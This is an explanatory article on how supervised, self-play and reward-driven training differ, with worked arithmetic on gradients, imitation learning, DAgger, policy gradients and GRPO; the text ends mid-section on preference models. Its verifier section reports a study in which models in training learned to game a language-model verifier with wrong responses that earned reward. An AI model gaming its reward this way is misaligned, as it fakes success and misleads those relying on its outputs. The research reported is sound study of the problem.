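# Feedback signals in supervised, self-play and reward-driven machine learning

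## How training changes a model, and what counts as feedback

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers build software from examples of good behaviour, or from scores for behaviour, rather than writing out its rules. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe two situations that call for it. People read handwriting easily but cannot explain how, so they can supply examples but no rules. Very few people can play master-level chess or run a national power grid, but many can judge how well an attempt went, so they can supply a score. A program can also practise by playing against copies of itself, as chess and Go programs have done.

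The computer does much the same thing in each case. It changes numbers inside a model, a little at a time, to improve some measure of performance. The cases differ in the feedback that drives these changes.

### Parameters, objective and gradient

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of the labels "house", "car", "person" and "pet". Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function. Neural networks are models that pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a review of neural networks, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the parameters to knobs on a machine. A typical network of that time had hundreds of millions of parameters, and large language models now have far more.

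The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. For the photographs, it measures how far the model's scores are from the correct ones, so training lowers it. For a game-playing program, it may be the average result, which training raises.

The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the objective changes as that parameter alone increases. One step of gradient descent moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the objective.

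The arithmetic is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter, w, that predicts a number by multiplying its input by w. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The model predicts 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, the new w is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring w ever closer to 3, where the error is zero, although the program was never given that value.

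The procedure is the same with many parameters. LeCun and colleagues describe the objective as a hilly landscape over all possible parameter settings, with the gradient showing the steepest way down from the model's current position. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the output through the layers. In practice, the computer estimates the gradient from a few examples, takes a step, and repeats with another few. This is stochastic gradient descent, called "stochastic" because each small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the examples.

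### What "machine learning is parameter optimisation" asserts

Because of this procedure, machine learning is often described as parameter optimisation. Some lecturers define the goal of training as finding the parameter values with the lowest error of all, as Kutuzov (2023) does in *Training as optimization*. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook, more modestly describes training as a search for parameters that "significantly" reduce the cost. This description fits practice better, because engineers usually stop when the average error stops falling, without proof that they have reached the lowest possible error.

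Training is a search for parameter values that improve an objective. This description is broad and includes methods that do not use a gradient. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe evolutionary methods that try out a set of fixed players, keep the ones that collect the most reward, vary them at random and try again. If the players differ only in their parameters, this is also parameter optimisation.

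But a description that fits nearly every trained system cannot tell one kind of training from another. It leaves at least four things open:

- Who produces the data? It may be people, another model, or the learner itself.
- Does the feedback name the right answer, or does it score an attempt?
- How often does feedback arrive? Dense feedback comes at every step, and sparse feedback comes as one score for a whole attempt.
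- Do the data change as the learner changes?

The description also does not directly show how a model will behave on inputs that were not part of its training, although people often draw such conclusions from it.

### Answers and scores

Sutton and Barto consider the most important difference between reinforcement learning (RL), which is training on rewards, and other kinds of learning to be that RL uses evaluative rather than instructive feedback. Instructive feedback gives the correct action. Evaluative feedback rates the action the learner took, without indicating whether a better one was available. In their pure forms, instructive feedback is independent of the learner's action, while evaluative feedback depends entirely on it.

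Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, adds that a score does not indicate which direction would be an improvement. For example, if the one-parameter model predicts 2 and the program receives the right answer, 6, it can calculate that the prediction was too low by 4. If it receives only a score of −16, it cannot determine whether to raise or lower the prediction. It has to try another prediction, such as 3, and compare the new score of −9 with the first to find the right direction.

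Barto and Dietterich give the example of a person looking for mobile-phone reception. The signal bars show how good reception is where the caller is standing, but not where it is best or even which way to walk, so the caller has to walk around and remember the good places.

This makes exploration (trying actions that do not currently look best) unavoidable. Barto and Dietterich give a logical argument for it. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop at the entry because it is recognisable on its own, but finding the better of two options requires examining both, because being better is a relation between them.

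A simple experiment by Sutton and Barto illustrates this problem. They generated 2,000 problems at random, each with ten actions whose average rewards the program did not know, and gave the program 1,000 tries at each problem. A version that always took the action with the highest average reward so far found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first tries of the best action gave poor rewards, and it never went back to it. A version that acted at random a tenth of the time usually found the best action, but it kept making random choices afterward, so it never chose that action more than 91% of the time. Instructive feedback removes this particular problem because it gives the learner the correct answer whatever the learner tries.

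The two kinds of feedback are therefore not interchangeable. Barto and Dietterich point out that anyone can turn a task with known answers into a task with scores by hiding the answer and reporting only the size of the error. They add that it is not clear why anyone would want to, since the new task is harder. There is no general way to do the reverse, because the best action may not be among the past attempts that were scored.

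Real feedback often mixes evaluation and instruction. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents on whatever came back after each action, such as a user's reply or a program's output. A passing test shows only that the action worked. A user who writes "you should have checked the file first" is saying both that the action was wrong and what the agent should have done instead. Their system turned every usable reaction into a score of +1, −1 or 0. When a reaction also contained a correction, the system added a hint to the prompt, then trained the model without the hint to match the predictions it had made with it. Scores were available far more often, but corrections held more information, so Wang and colleagues combined both in one update. These corrections are not purely instructive in Sutton and Barto's sense, since what the user writes depends on what the agent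 did, so evaluative and instructive feedback are better read as two ends of a range.

### Where text prediction belongs

A language model gets most of its early training from unlabelled text. The computer hides part of a passage and the model predicts what is missing. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) calls this "fill in the blanks" training, usually known as self-supervised learning. In today's chat systems, the missing part is normally the next token, which is a word or part of one.

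Self-supervised learning gives instructive feedback, as supervised learning does, although researchers often list the two separately because no person wrote the labels in self-supervised learning. When a model learns to predict the next word of a passage, the right answer is the word in the data, whatever the model predicted. Other words may be just as sensible, and the word in the data may even make the statement false. For example, if the author wrote "couch", a model that gives a high probability to "sofa" is still updated towards "couch".

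This stage produces a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Developers then often apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. The feedback in SFT is also instructive, and it differs from the feedback in the earlier stage mainly in who chose the text.

### Policies, rollouts and the source of the data

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A chess program's policy gives probabilities to moves. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt using a policy, such as a full game or a full answer.

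Training is on-policy when it uses the model's own current attempts, and off-policy when it uses data from another source, such as a human expert, a different model or a much older version of the same model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy imitation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but made in positions a novice will seldom reach. It compares on-policy reinforcement learning to playing one's own games without a coach, where the positions are relevant but the only feedback is the result.

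Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set the two objectives side by side for language models. Write x for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to that response:

- SFT makes the average of −log π(y | x) as small as possible, where x and y both come from a fixed data set.
- RL makes the average of r(x, y) as large as possible, where r is the reward, x comes from a data set, and y comes from the model itself.

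The important difference is where y comes from. In SFT the examples stay fixed as the parameters change, whereas in RL every parameter update also changes the responses used for the next update. More generally, Barto and Dietterich note that supervised learning assumes a fixed distribution of data, while in RL the learner picks its own data points.

The table gives the usual answers to the four open questions.

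| Kind of training | Who produces the data? | Answer or score? | How often? | Do the data change with the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given answers (text prediction, SFT) | People or another model | Answer | Every token | No |
| Rewards (RL) | The learner, on tasks that others set | Score | Often once per rollout | Yes |
| Self-play | Copies or roles of the learner | Either | Once per game, or every move | Yes |

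Unlike supervised and reward-driven learning, self-play is defined by who produces the data, rather than by whether the feedback is a score or an answer. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto describe a program that learns noughts and crosses against an opponent, then ask what would happen if the same algorithm played against itself, with both sides learning. The learning rule stays the same and only the opponent changes. Self-play can therefore be combined with either kind of feedback. A program can learn from the result of each game, which is a score, or it can run a long search at each position and train its policy to predict the move the search selected, which is an answer.

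In RL for language models, the reward commonly arrives once per rollout. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how widely used methods then spread that single number over all the tokens. Thinking Machines Lab instead let the learner write its own response and had a stronger model grade every token. This is on-policy, as in RL, but the feedback is as dense as in SFT, so a model that learns from its own attempts doesn't have to rely on sparse feedback.

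### A model with three choices

A very small model is useful for comparing the updates that each kind of feedback produces. It answers a single question by picking A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2 or C with probability 0.1. C is correct, so the model is wrong 90% of the time and puts most of its probability on one wrong answer.

Its adjustable numbers are three scores, a, b and c, one for each answer. (These are the model's internal scores and have nothing to do with reward.) A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

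probability of A = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c))

and likewise for B and C. Take a = 1.946, b = 0.693 and c = 0. The exponentials are then 7, 2 and 1, their total is 10, and the probabilities come out at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the differences between scores matter. As Sutton and Barto note, adding 1,000 to all of them would change nothing.

Softmax also makes the probabilities sum to 1, so changing one score changes every probability. Raising c from 0 to 0.1 lifts the probability of C from 0.100 to about 0.109. The probability of A falls to about 0.693 and that of B to about 0.198, although a and b stay the same. A real network computes the scores from its parameters, but it then turns them into probabilities in the same way.

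With instructive feedback, this model receives the letter C every time. With evaluative feedback, it receives a reward of 1 if it picked C and 0 otherwise, which a verifier (a program or procedure that checks attempts) could supply. On-policy, the model picks C once in ten attempts on average, and there is about a 35% chance that ten attempts in a row will include no C.

Off-policy data can contain C much more often, but they reflect the choices of a different source. Suppose that source picks each letter a third of the time. Its average reward is about 0.33, while the model's own is 0.1. Sutton and Barto give the standard correction, importance sampling, which weights each attempt by the model's probability of making it divided by the source's. For C, the weight is 0.1 divided by one third, or 0.3. C makes up a third of the attempts, so weighting its reward by 0.3 gives the model's true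 average of 0.1. The correction works only if the source has some chance of picking every answer the model might pick. If the source never tried C, the estimated average reward would be zero, however many attempts the data included.

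## Learning from given answers

A supervised update starts with an input and its correct answer. The computer runs the input through the model, measures how low a probability the model assigned to the answer, and changes the parameters to raise that probability.

### One update, step by step

The usual loss (the error that training lowers) is cross-entropy. When there is one correct answer, cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The three-choice model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 0.1, so its loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61.

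In terms of the three scores, the loss is log(exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c)) − c. Its gradient is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), where the entry for each wrong answer is that answer's probability and the entry for the correct answer is its probability minus 1. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so the push on the three scores is (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), whichever answer the model would have picked.

With a step size of 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32, and the loss falls to 1.12. A second step raises C's probability to about 0.58. B becomes slightly more probable in the first step even though its score falls, because A's score falls further. The push on C's score weakens as the model improves, and is only +0.1 once C has a probability of 0.9.

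### Every token is a target

For text, the computer repeats this calculation at every token. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the loss as a sum over the tokens of the given response. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens, it is

loss = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

If the model gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which add up to 3.22. This sum equals −log 0.04, where 0.04 is the probability of the whole response (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1). Each probability is conditioned on the given text before it, so the third depends on the given second token even if the model would have written a different one.

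SFT applies this loss to example responses. Jiang and colleagues liken it to behaviour cloning, an older method that trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, and note that the results depend heavily on the quality of the examples. They cite a model that followed instructions about as well as much larger ones after fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

The sum counts every token equally, regardless of the token's consequences. Suppose a worked solution ends "so the total is 42". The model gives "so" a probability of 0.1 because "thus" and "therefore" fit just as well, and it gives "42" a probability of 0.1 because it assigns a higher probability to a different total. Both tokens have a loss of 2.30, and both scores get a push of +0.9, although only "42" determines whether the solution is right.

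Researchers have tried to change this weighting. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) makes the general case for giving some tokens priority. Jiang and colleagues describe one method that estimates how much each token contributes to training and removes the uninformative ones. Another method multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gave it. That would cut both pushes in the example from 0.9 to 0.09, so it would not distinguish "so" from "42" either.

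### Copying the whole distribution

People often disagree about the right answer. Suppose 100 people answer the three-choice question, and 60 write the correct answer, C, while 30 write A and 10 write B. The average push on each score is the share of people who gave that answer minus the model's probability for it. For the starting model, this is (0.3 − 0.7, 0.1 − 0.2, 0.6 − 0.1), or (−0.4, −0.1, +0.5). The push reaches zero only when the model's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A model that samples from those probabilities is wrong 40% of the time, as often as the people who wrote the data.

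Cross-entropy even penalises a model for being right more often than its data. A model whose probabilities match the data has an average loss of about 0.90. A model that gives C a probability of 0.98 and the other two answers 0.01 each has an average loss of about 1.85, because it assigns such low probabilities to the answers of the 40 people who were wrong. However, a program that always takes the matching model's most probable answer would still choose C every time.

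Distillation replaces the people who write the answers with another model, the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher writes responses and the student learns to reproduce them, as in SFT. The student can also learn to match the teacher's full probabilities at each token. Suppose the student gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The push on the student's scores is the teacher's probabilities minus the student's, or (−0.5, −0.1, +0.6). A single update then gives the student information it would otherwise have to estimate from many of the teacher's answers.

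*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), which covers distillation for models that handle both images and text, measures the mismatch between teacher and student with KL divergence. This is the cross-entropy minus the teacher's own uncertainty, and since the teacher does not change, both have the same gradient. Li and colleagues point out that developers cannot match the full probabilities of closed models such as GPT and Gemini because they do not have access to them. Developers can still train on those models' written responses.

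### AlphaGo's first policy network

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-size Go without a handicap, began its training by copying human players' moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe a 13-layer network that takes a board position and gives a probability to every legal move. They took nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server and held back a million for testing. Each update adjusted the network to give a higher probability to the human player's move across a batch of 16 positions. Training took 340 million updates over about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

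The best version of AlphaGo's move-prediction network predicted the human's move in 57.0% of the held-out positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. It averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which made it too slow for AlphaGo's search. The version that AlphaGo used in matches scored 55.4%.

These percentages measure agreement with people, not the share of good moves. A position can have several good moves, and the update used only the move the human chose, regardless of who won the game. Even so, Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy made the program much stronger. They rated Go programs on a scale where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. Playing without search, the network scored 1,517, above the search program Pachi (1,298) but well below the full AlphaGo (2,890).

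Copying the whole distribution of human moves helped AlphaGo's search. Further training on game results produced a stronger player, but the search worked better when it took its candidate moves from the original network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a diverse set of promising moves, while training on results favours a single best move.

### Drifting away from the expert

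Barto and Dietterich point out that supervised learning gives more weight to inputs that are more common in the data. An input that never occurs has no weight. This matters in a game or a conversation, because the learner's actions help determine what it faces next. It matters little for a program that labels photographs, because its label does not affect which photograph comes next.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes two video-game programs whose training examples did not show how to recover from mistakes. The first learned to steer a kart by copying a human driver on a track that floats in space. More laps of human driving did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all much alike and did not include the recoveries it needed. The second learned *Super Mario Bros.* from a planning algorithm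 that played almost perfectly. The algorithm always jumped well before an obstacle, so the program had no examples of how to get free when it was right up against one, and it often stayed stuck.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches. Then the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound assumes nothing about what the learner does in unfamiliar situations, so it has to allow for a learner that gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

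*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple way to see where the square comes from. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers then gets all the remaining steps wrong. Take ε = 0.001:

| Steps in the episode | Expected wrong steps if the learner recovers at once | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's bound |
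|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the length of an episode from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the number of errors made by a learner that never recovers from a mistake. A longer episode gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps to get wrong afterwards. The growth slows in very long episodes because the number of errors cannot exceed the number of steps.

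### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner, and repeat from step 2.

The feedback is still instructive, but the learner's own actions now produce the situations it is trained on. In the kart game, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of data.

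DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that DAgger collects and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total cost grows only in proportion to T. When a single mistake ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. This is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that DAgger cannot improve on plain imitation in the worst case. DAgger also requires an expert to answer questions throughout training.

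Plain imitation can also do better than the T²ε bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that error need not grow quadratically when the learner trains with cross-entropy and uses the same parameters at every step. The losses summed over an episode measure how low a probability the model assigns to the expert's whole path, so a low total also limits the chance of leaving that path at any point. The result assumes that some setting of the parameters can reproduce the expert's policy, which may not be true when a small model copies a much larger one.

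### Whether language models drift

In training, a language model predicts each token from the given text, but in use it predicts from text it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* measured it on 1,000 held-out examples with responses longer than 100 tokens. The paper added up a student model's divergence from its teacher model twice, once with the given text as context and once with the student's own text. The gap between the two totals grew with response length.

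An odd word does not always make the rest of the text collapse. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. It also notes that sampling several answers and taking the most common one makes models more accurate, which would not happen if errors compounded uniformly. Most slips in ordinary prose are probably easy to recover from, like mistakes with a small u.

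Errors matter more when later steps build on them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect with a clean history but still got worse with a faulty one. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the context may have helped.

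In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found a similar pattern in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model made far fewer unsupported claims after supported ones (29% against 74%), so its errors were rarer but more clustered. Some of this clustering may reflect harder parts of a topic, although Chakrabarti limited the comparison to answers that contained both kinds of claim.

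The clearest evidence of drift away from an expert comes from coding agents, which search files, edit code and run tests over dozens of turns. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared two student models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert whose work the students had trained on. They ran each model 50 times on ten problems and converted the history at every turn into a list of numbers representing its content. The students' histories diverged sharply from the expert's between about turn 10 and turn 30, then more slowly.

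Lauffer and colleagues then had a student start each task and the expert take over at a random turn. In one run, the expert fixed a bug that the student had failed to find in 29 turns. Compared with ordinary imitation, training on the expert's part of successful runs raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, by 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues used a version closer to DAgger, in which student and teacher took turns at random, the teacher's share shrank over time, and the teacher supplied the answer at every turn. Their 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with on-policy distillation, the best alternative they tested.

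These gains depended on whose actions the student copied. Lauffer and colleagues' larger student solved 31.2% of the problems before this training and 40.0% after it. When they also trained it on its own turns from the same successful runs, it solved only 31.8%.

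## Learning from rewards

It is often easier to score an attempt than to obtain a right answer. But the score comes from outside the model, perhaps from a compiler or a person, and cannot be differentiated to find which parameter changes would raise it. The policy gradient can be estimated without differentiating the score.

### From average reward to an update

The objective is the average reward. For the three-choice model, this is the reward for each answer times the probability of picking it:

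average reward = π(A) r(A) + π(B) r(B) + π(C) r(C)

If C earns 1 and the other answers earn 0, the average is 0.1. The rewards are fixed numbers and only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the gradient is

r(A) × gradient of π(A) + r(B) × gradient of π(B) + r(C) × gradient of π(C)

With three answers, a computer could work this out directly. A language model can write far too many different responses for that, so the computer needs a form it can estimate from a few attempts. A rule of calculus provides one. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p. Substituting this into each term gives

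π(A) × r(A) × gradient of log π(A) + the same for B + the same for C

Each term is now weighted by the probability that the model gives that answer, so the sum is an average over the model's own attempts. To estimate this average, the computer samples an answer from the model, scores it, and multiplies the reward by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. It then averages the results over several attempts. The sum is called the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that uses it is REINFORCE.

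Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extends the derivation to rollouts with many steps. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of the model's actions, plus terms for how the environment responded. The environment terms do not depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. A model can therefore learn from the results of running code it writes without a mathematical description of the computer that ran it.

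### The supervised update, scaled by the chance of success

When the three-choice model picks C, the gradient of log π(C) with respect to its scores is (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), the same as the supervised update. When it picks A or B, the reward is 0 and the scores don't change. The model picks C in one of ten attempts on average, so the average update is 0.1 times the supervised update, or (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09). With a step size of 1, the average reward update raises the probability of C from 0.1 to about 0.114, compared with 0.32 for the supervised update.

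The same relation holds in general. As Tajwar and colleagues explain in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on a pass-or-fail reward maximises the probability of success, while supervised learning maximises its logarithm. They prove that when many different responses would pass, the gradient of the logarithm is the average gradient over the successful attempts. Training on a pass-or-fail reward is therefore, on average, like supervised learning on the model's own successes, with smaller steps when successes are rarer. Jiang and colleagues make the connection in the other direction, treating SFT as reinforcement learning in which the given response earns a reward of 1 divided by its probability. In the three-choice model, C would earn 10 instead of 1, which cancels the factor of 0.1.

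Now suppose the model picks C only once in a million attempts, with A and B still in a ratio of 7 to 2. The supervised push on C's score is almost +1, while the average reward push is about a millionth of that. The average is so small because nearly every attempt changes nothing, though a rare success produces a full-sized update. The chance of any success in a thousand attempts is about 0.1%. With a step size of 1, ten supervised updates raise the probability of C above one half. A program that updates only on its own successes would need about 1.25 million attempts to make the same ten updates, and almost all of those attempts would be needed to reach the first two successes.

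Tajwar and colleagues trained the same kind of image classifier in two ways on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One way used cross-entropy, and the other used REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. The classifier improved steadily with cross-entropy, but with REINFORCE it made no meaningful progress from its low starting success rate, even with a very large number of attempts per photograph.

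One remedy is to divide the sum of the successful gradients by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the update becomes ten times as large. With enough attempts per photograph, the method closely matched cross-entropy. But if every attempt fails, the update is still zero.

### Baselines and groups

Policy gradients are also noisy. Suppose a scorer gives 101 points for C and 100 for A or B. The average gradient is the same as before, because adding a constant to every reward does not change how much better C is, but individual updates become much larger. The log-probability of A has the gradient (+0.3, −0.2, −0.1), so picking A once, with its reward of 100, raises A's score by 30. These updates cancel out only over a very large number of attempts.

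The usual solution is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would normally get. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the advantage. With the original rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.1, C has an advantage of +0.9 and the other two answers have −0.1. The updates are then:

- (−0.03, +0.02, +0.01) after picking A
- (+0.07, −0.08, +0.01) after picking B
- (−0.63, −0.18, +0.81) after picking C

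These again average (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09) when weighted by the probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Lambert notes that a baseline does not change the average update as long as it does not depend on the action it is compared with. The probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by a constant baseline still gives zero.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for language models, gets its baseline from a second network, the value model. This network predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, points out that the value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so it adds a great deal of memory and computation. The Chinese company used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the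 group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the three-choice model makes eight attempts and picks A five times, B once and C twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each C has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the average push on each score is the total advantage of the attempts that picked that answer, divided by eight. This is about −0.36 for A, −0.07 for B and +0.43 for C. One step of size 1 raises the probability of C from 0.1 to about 0.19.

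| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

When every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs need a rule to avoid dividing by it.) This happens to about 43% of groups of eight when each attempt has a 10% or 90% chance of success, and to more than 99.999% when the chance is one in a million. Some of the methods that Jiang and colleagues survey therefore keep choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty as the model improves.

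Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Tajwar and colleagues write each method's gradient as a weight times the gradient of the success probability p. The weight is 1 for plain reinforcement learning, 1/p for supervised learning, and 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. For a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, these weights are 1, 100 and about 10. For a prompt it solves 99% of the time, they are 1, about 1 and about 10. GRPO therefore puts extra weight on very easy prompts as well as very hard ones.

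Both PPO and GRPO limit how much the model changes. Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so developers often make several updates from one batch, and by the later updates the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. The algorithms correct for this with importance sampling, which weights the advantage by the response's current probability divided by its probability when it was generated. They also stop rewarding changes in this ratio beyond a set limit. If the limit is 20%, they stop using a good response from that batch to raise its own probability once that probability has risen by 20%. Many versions also subtract a KL divergence penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

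### One score for thousands of tokens

A verifier often returns only pass or fail, at most one bit of information, for a response of thousands of tokens. Methods without a value model apply the same advantage to every token in the response. The update therefore makes correct steps less likely when a solution fails because of an error in its last line, and it makes a pointless detour more likely when the solution still reaches the right answer.

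Comparing many attempts helps assign some of this credit correctly. Suppose all eight responses in a group begin with "so" and two are correct. The total advantage for "so" is 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. If the two correct responses are the only ones that use a certain useful substitution, its total advantage is about +3.46. But a useful step still gets a negative advantage when it appears in a failed attempt, and the computer may need many attempts to separate the step's effect from that of the rest of the response.

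A value model could in principle assign credit token by token, because its prediction should fall when the response goes wrong. DeepSeek-AI argues that this is hard for long reasoning, where a model may make a mistake and correct it later, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final result. In its tests on mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but came close to it after careful tuning.

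### Verifiers

The policy gradient raises the measured reward, whether or not the measurement is right. If a wrong response gets a high score, the update makes similar responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and training reinforces them further. Researchers call the exploitation of such scoring errors reward hacking. A scoring error has no effect if the model never produces a response that triggers it.

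For mathematics, a verifier usually checks whether the final answer matches a reference answer. For programs, it checks whether the code passes a set of tests. A correct answer can still come from unsound reasoning, and a program that passes the tests can fail on other inputs. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it was difficult to determine whether they were correct.

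Fixed rules can fail to recognise a correct answer written in an unusual form, so some developers use a language model to compare the response with a reference answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how models exploit the errors of such verifiers during training. The six verifiers they measured had balanced accuracies of 93% to 99% on ordinary answers from the model in training, but they also accepted some responses that contained no solution. In 12 of 36 training runs, the model learned to produce such responses, which were wrong but earned the reward.

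All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, because GRPO gives an accepted response a very large advantage when the other seven fail, but a small one when many others are correct. The type of bad response that took over first had the highest product of initial frequency and verifier acceptance rate. Lyu and colleagues had added such responses to the model's earlier training data, and the problem did not appear in three control runs without them. The experiment shows how exploitation starts once a model sometimes produces bad responses, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

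### Preference models

Many tasks, such as writing a clear explanation, have no answer to check. Developers instead collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one people prefer, and fit a reward model that gives each response a score. The usual link between the scores and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

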